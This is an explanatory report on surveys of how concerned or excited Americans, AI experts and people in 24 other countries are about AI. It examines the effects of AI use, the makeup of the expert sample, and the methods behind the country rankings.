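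### Whether using AI makes people less concerned

In the June 2025 survey, concern differed most between frequent and infrequent users of AI. Among people who thought they interacted with AI several times a day or more, 42% were more concerned than excited, compared with 62% of those who thought they did so less than several times a week. Other pollsters have found the same pattern. YouGov (2026) reported in March that 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all adults.

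Lower concern among AI users could easily arise because people who dislike AI avoid it, and not because trying AI makes people worry less. For example, an artist who thinks chatbots are built on stolen work won't use one, and she will appear in the data as a concerned non-user even though she was concerned before she decided not to use AI.

Pew's measure of AI use partly reflects awareness, because people can only report the AI they notice. Someone whose email provider filters spam with AI may not count it. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports that in December 2022, 44% of people who recognized all six everyday uses of AI in a quiz thought they interacted with it several times a day or more, compared with 12% of those who scored lowest. Some people in the "less often" group therefore probably encounter AI as much as anybody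 else.

Education may also explain a small part of the 20-point gap in concern between the most and least frequent users of AI, because highly educated people interact with AI more and are less concerned. If concern depended only on education, the gap would be about 3 points, based on approximate population shares for each level of education.

The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly. If using AI reduced concern as much as the 20-point gap suggests, that 16-point increase would, all else equal, have lowered the share of adults who are more concerned than excited by about 3 points. That share instead rose by 1 point. Other developments could have hidden an effect of that size, so this is only weak evidence against one.

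The idea that using AI reduces concern fits young adults less well. In June 2025, 74% of people under 30 interacted with AI at least several times a week, more than any older group and compared with 46% of people 65 and over. A year later, after the largest rise in concern of any age group, a majority of people under 30 were more concerned than excited. Many of them must be regular users. If young adults' habits had not changed by 2026, and 62% of the infrequent users among them were concerned, the same share as among infrequent users of all ages in 2025, then about 53% of the more frequent young users must have been concerned. Among frequent users of all ages in 2025, the share was 42% to 45%.

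Both patterns appear in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's mid-2026 survey. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the US, compared with 29% of heavy users. But 47% of people under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 30% of people 65 and over, even though the older group was more than twice as likely not to have used AI in that month. Using AI may still make some people less concerned, but if so, the effect hasn't been large enough to offset whatever is worrying young people.

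Following the same people over time would be a better test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both its early and mid-2026 surveys, so it could check whether those who started using AI became less negative about it than those who didn't, but its report doesn't include that comparison. The comparison would still leave some doubt, since people may start using AI because they have already become less negative about it. An experiment that randomly assigned some non-users to try AI for a few months would provide stronger evidence.

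## How AI experts and people in other countries answer the same question

AI experts are much less concerned about AI than the public is. In Pew's 2024 survey of 1,013 experts, 47% said they were more excited than concerned, and 15% said they were more concerned than excited. Among US adults surveyed that August, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned.

### Whom Pew counted as an expert

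Nobody keeps a list of American AI experts, so Pew made its own from authors and presenters at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning research conference, to trade shows, a finance summit and meetings on ethics and government. Pew identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the US and emailed the 7,933 whose addresses it could find. Respondents had to confirm that they lived in the US and that their work or research related to AI.

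The first invitations, in August 2024, brought in very few completed surveys. Pew paused until the academic year had started, then rewrote the invitation and began offering a $25 gift card. It closed the survey on October 31. Pew Research Center (2025) gives a response rate of 12%, which includes in its base the 444 people Pew never contacted because it had no address for them. About 13% of the people it emailed responded.

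The typical respondent was more like a young academic than an executive at an AI company. Of the respondents, 66% worked at a college or university, 21% at a private company, 4% at nonprofits and 2% in government. Among all respondents, 40% were students, 40% were under 30, 74% were men and half were Asian.

Pew did not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the makeup of AI experts as a group. In Pew's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence*, senior researcher Brian Kennedy explains that the results represent only the experts who responded. Pew gives a margin of error of 3.1 points, but it emailed every expert it could, so who chose to reply affects the results much more than chance does.

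Pew also interviewed 30 of the respondents for about half an hour each. It chose roughly equal numbers of men and women, and of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts, so the interviews show some of the reasons behind experts' views but not how common they are. One expert was excited about more accurate breast cancer diagnosis, while another worried that AI lets people spread misinformation on a much larger scale.

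### Where experts and the public disagree

The table compares the experts with the 5,410 US adults Pew surveyed in August 2024. "Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned, and the predictions are for the next 20 years.

| Answer | AI experts | Public | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% | +52 |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | +50 |
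| AI will have a positive impact on the US | 56% | 17% | +39 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | −25 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% | −31 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | −20 |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | +4 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Would like more control over how AI is used in their own life | 57% | 55% | +2 |
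| More concerned that the government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | 58% | −2 |

Experts and the public differ most on what they expect to gain from AI. They agree on several of the risks, though not on jobs or human connection. This helps explain how experts can be both so worried and so excited. 70% of experts were highly concerned about inaccurate information, but only 53% were more concerned than excited or equally concerned and excited. At least roughly one expert in six was therefore highly concerned about inaccurate information but still more excited than concerned overall.

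A larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found much the same pattern. The paper compares answers from 4,260 AI researchers in 92 countries with a 2023 government survey of the British public. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three harms. The comparison is rough because one group was global and the other British, though the UK-based researchers didn't differ much from the rest.

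Experts are more pessimistic than the public about some jobs, including those of truck drivers and lawyers. In Pew's survey, 62% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. One likely reason is that experts think AI is more capable. 51% of them thought AI would drive people around better than professional drivers do, compared with 19% of the public (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*).

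In both groups, 38% said they were equally concerned and excited, but they may have meant different things by it. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Experts who answer "equally" are therefore more likely than other people to feel strongly both ways, while others may choose it because they have no firm view.

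### Whether the sample's make-up creates the gap

Pew's expert sample was mostly men, and male experts were much more likely than female experts to be more excited than concerned about AI (53% against 30%). In a sample split evenly between men and women, about 42% would have been more excited than concerned, which would narrow the 36-point gap between experts and the public by only 5 or 6 points. Even female experts were twice as likely as men in the general public (15%) to be more excited than concerned.

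The experts were also younger than the public and much more likely to be Asian. Pew's breakdown of the public's answers by group can be used to estimate how US adults would have answered if they had resembled the experts in one of these respects. The estimate averages the groups' answers, weighting each group by its share of the expert sample.

| Group | More excited | More concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
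| US adults, as surveyed | 11% | 51% |
| US adults with the experts' mix of men and women | 13% | 48% |
| US adults with the experts' mix of ages | 15% | 45% |
| US adults with the experts' racial and ethnic mix | 18% | 39% |
| AI experts | 47% | 15% |

Race makes the largest difference, because only 28% of Asian adults in the general public were more concerned than excited. These estimates are approximate, because the figure for Asian adults covers mainly English speakers and the age groups in the two surveys don't match exactly.

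Together, the three adjustments remove about 13 points of the 36-point gap between experts and the public in excitement, and 21 points of the 36-point gap in concern. Adjusting for education would remove a few more, since 86% of the experts had a postgraduate degree, and Americans with one are less concerned than average. But adding the adjustments counts some differences twice, because Asian Americans are younger and more educated on average than other Americans. The expert sample's make-up probably explains a good part of why experts are less concerned, but much less of why they are more excited.

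Among AI experts at private companies, 54% were more excited than concerned, compared with 45% at colleges and universities. If companies employ more than 21% of AI experts, which seems likely, correcting for where experts work would raise the 47% figure and widen the gap.

None of this corrects for who replied. Enthusiasts may have been more eager to take a survey about AI, or critics more eager to register their objections. But only an extreme difference between people who responded and people who didn't would remove the gap. For only 11% of everyone Pew emailed to be more excited than concerned, the figure would have to be about 6% among those who didn't respond, compared with 47% among those who did.

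### Knowing more and having more to gain

One explanation for the gap is that experts work with AI every day, so they may see that some fears are unfounded and know of uses that other people haven't heard about. A third of adults also weren't sure whether AI would harm or benefit them, compared with 9% of experts.

But someone can know a lot about training an image classifier and little about labor markets or friendship. Technical experts may not know much about the dangers of AI either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Experts who are already worried have more reason to study AI safety, so this doesn't show that studying it makes them worry. O'Donovan and colleagues consider it a mistake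 to blame public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, as they say scientists and policymakers have often done.

The other explanation is that experts have more to gain. They earn their salaries and research funding from work on AI, and it raises the value of their skills. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 56% expected it to be good for the country, so at least 20% expected to benefit without predicting a positive impact on the US. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, raise the same conflict of interest over training data. In their survey, 31% of AI practitioners and 4% of the public thought companies should be allowed to train AI on copyrighted work without consent.

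McClain and colleagues also found that 60% of AI experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups differed by only 9 points in excitement, so working for a company can't explain most of the gap in excitement between experts and the public, though academics also have a career interest in AI.

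Experts might also have been unusually excited about AI before they knew much about it or earned anything from it, because people choose their careers. Someone who finds AI dreary or frightening is less likely to spend five years on a doctorate in it, although some people go into the field because it frightens them.

The concern question can't separate these explanations because it measures feelings, which can differ even among people who agree on all the facts. Suppose a machine-learning engineer and a call-center worker both expect AI to answer most customer calls within five years. She is excited because she will help build the system, and he is concerned because it will replace him. Neither is mistaken, and a course in machine learning wouldn't change what he stands to lose. Specific predictions, such as how many truck drivers there will be in 2044, would be a better test of who knows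 more, because people can eventually check them.

The expert figures are now two years old, and newer publications do little to update them. O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026 but collected their answers in June and July 2024, just before Pew did. Loakman and Lin collected theirs in 2025 and found that 32% of practitioners and 74% of the public strongly believed AI systems were incapable of creativity. That fits Pew's finding that experts think AI is more capable than the public does, but it doesn't measure concern or excitement. Their sample also can't show whether experts have changed their minds since 2024, because it included only 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe, recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site.

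### Americans compared with people in 24 other countries

In 2025 Pew asked the concern question in 25 countries, and no country's public was nearly as excited as the US experts. Israel had the largest share of people who were more excited than concerned, at 29%. In South Korea, 16% were more concerned than excited, about the same share as among the experts, but most South Koreans were equally concerned and excited.

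Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* draws on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the US, conducted from January to April 2025, and on the American Trends Panel survey of June 9 to 15. Its US figures are therefore the same as the 2025 figures in Pew's trend. The table shows selected countries from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025).

| Country | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Don't know or refused |
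| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 3% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 1% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
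| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Each median is the middle country's figure for that answer, so large countries count no more than small ones. The three medians add up to 92% because the middle country can differ from one answer to the next. People who were more concerned outnumbered those who were more excited in every country except Israel and South Korea.

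Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) overstates Pew's finding. The US tied with Italy for the highest level of concern and was only 1 point ahead of Australia, well within the margin of error. The survey also left out most of the world's countries, including China.

Differences in survey method may also have affected the ranking. Most Americans answered online and Australians belonged to a mainly online panel, while people elsewhere were interviewed by telephone or in person. In the 13 countries surveyed by telephone, an average of about 47% said they were equally concerned and excited, compared with 38% in both the US and Australia. If people are more likely to give the middle answer to an interviewer, telephone surveys would understate concern relative to the US. This is uncertain, because the share giving that answer in Italy and Spain, both surveyed by telephone, was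 no higher than in the US.

Many people in some countries gave no answer, but this matters less. Leaving them out raises the concerned share from 19% to 26% in India and from 24% to 30% in Nigeria, both still far below 50%.

How much people have heard about AI explains little of the variation in concern between countries. The correlation between the share who had heard a lot about AI and the share who were more concerned than excited is about 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Japan had the highest share who had heard a lot (53%) but fairly low concern, while only 22% of Brazilians had heard a lot and nearly half were more concerned than excited. Within many countries, people who had heard a lot were more likely to be excited. In South Korea, for example, 39% of people who had heard a lot were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little,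 according to Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*.

Concern is more strongly related to trust in government. Countries where more people trust their own country to regulate AI effectively tend to have a smaller concerned share, with a correlation of about −0.5. In India 89% had this trust, compared with 44% in the US, 37% in Italy and 22% in Greece. Australia is an exception, because 65% trusted their country but 49% were more concerned than excited. Trust may reassure people about AI, but people who already like AI may also see less need for strict rules and so be easier to satisfy.

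In 18 of the 25 countries, older adults were more concerned than younger ones. The gap was especially large in Greece, where 59% of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of those under 35. The gap was relatively small in the United States.
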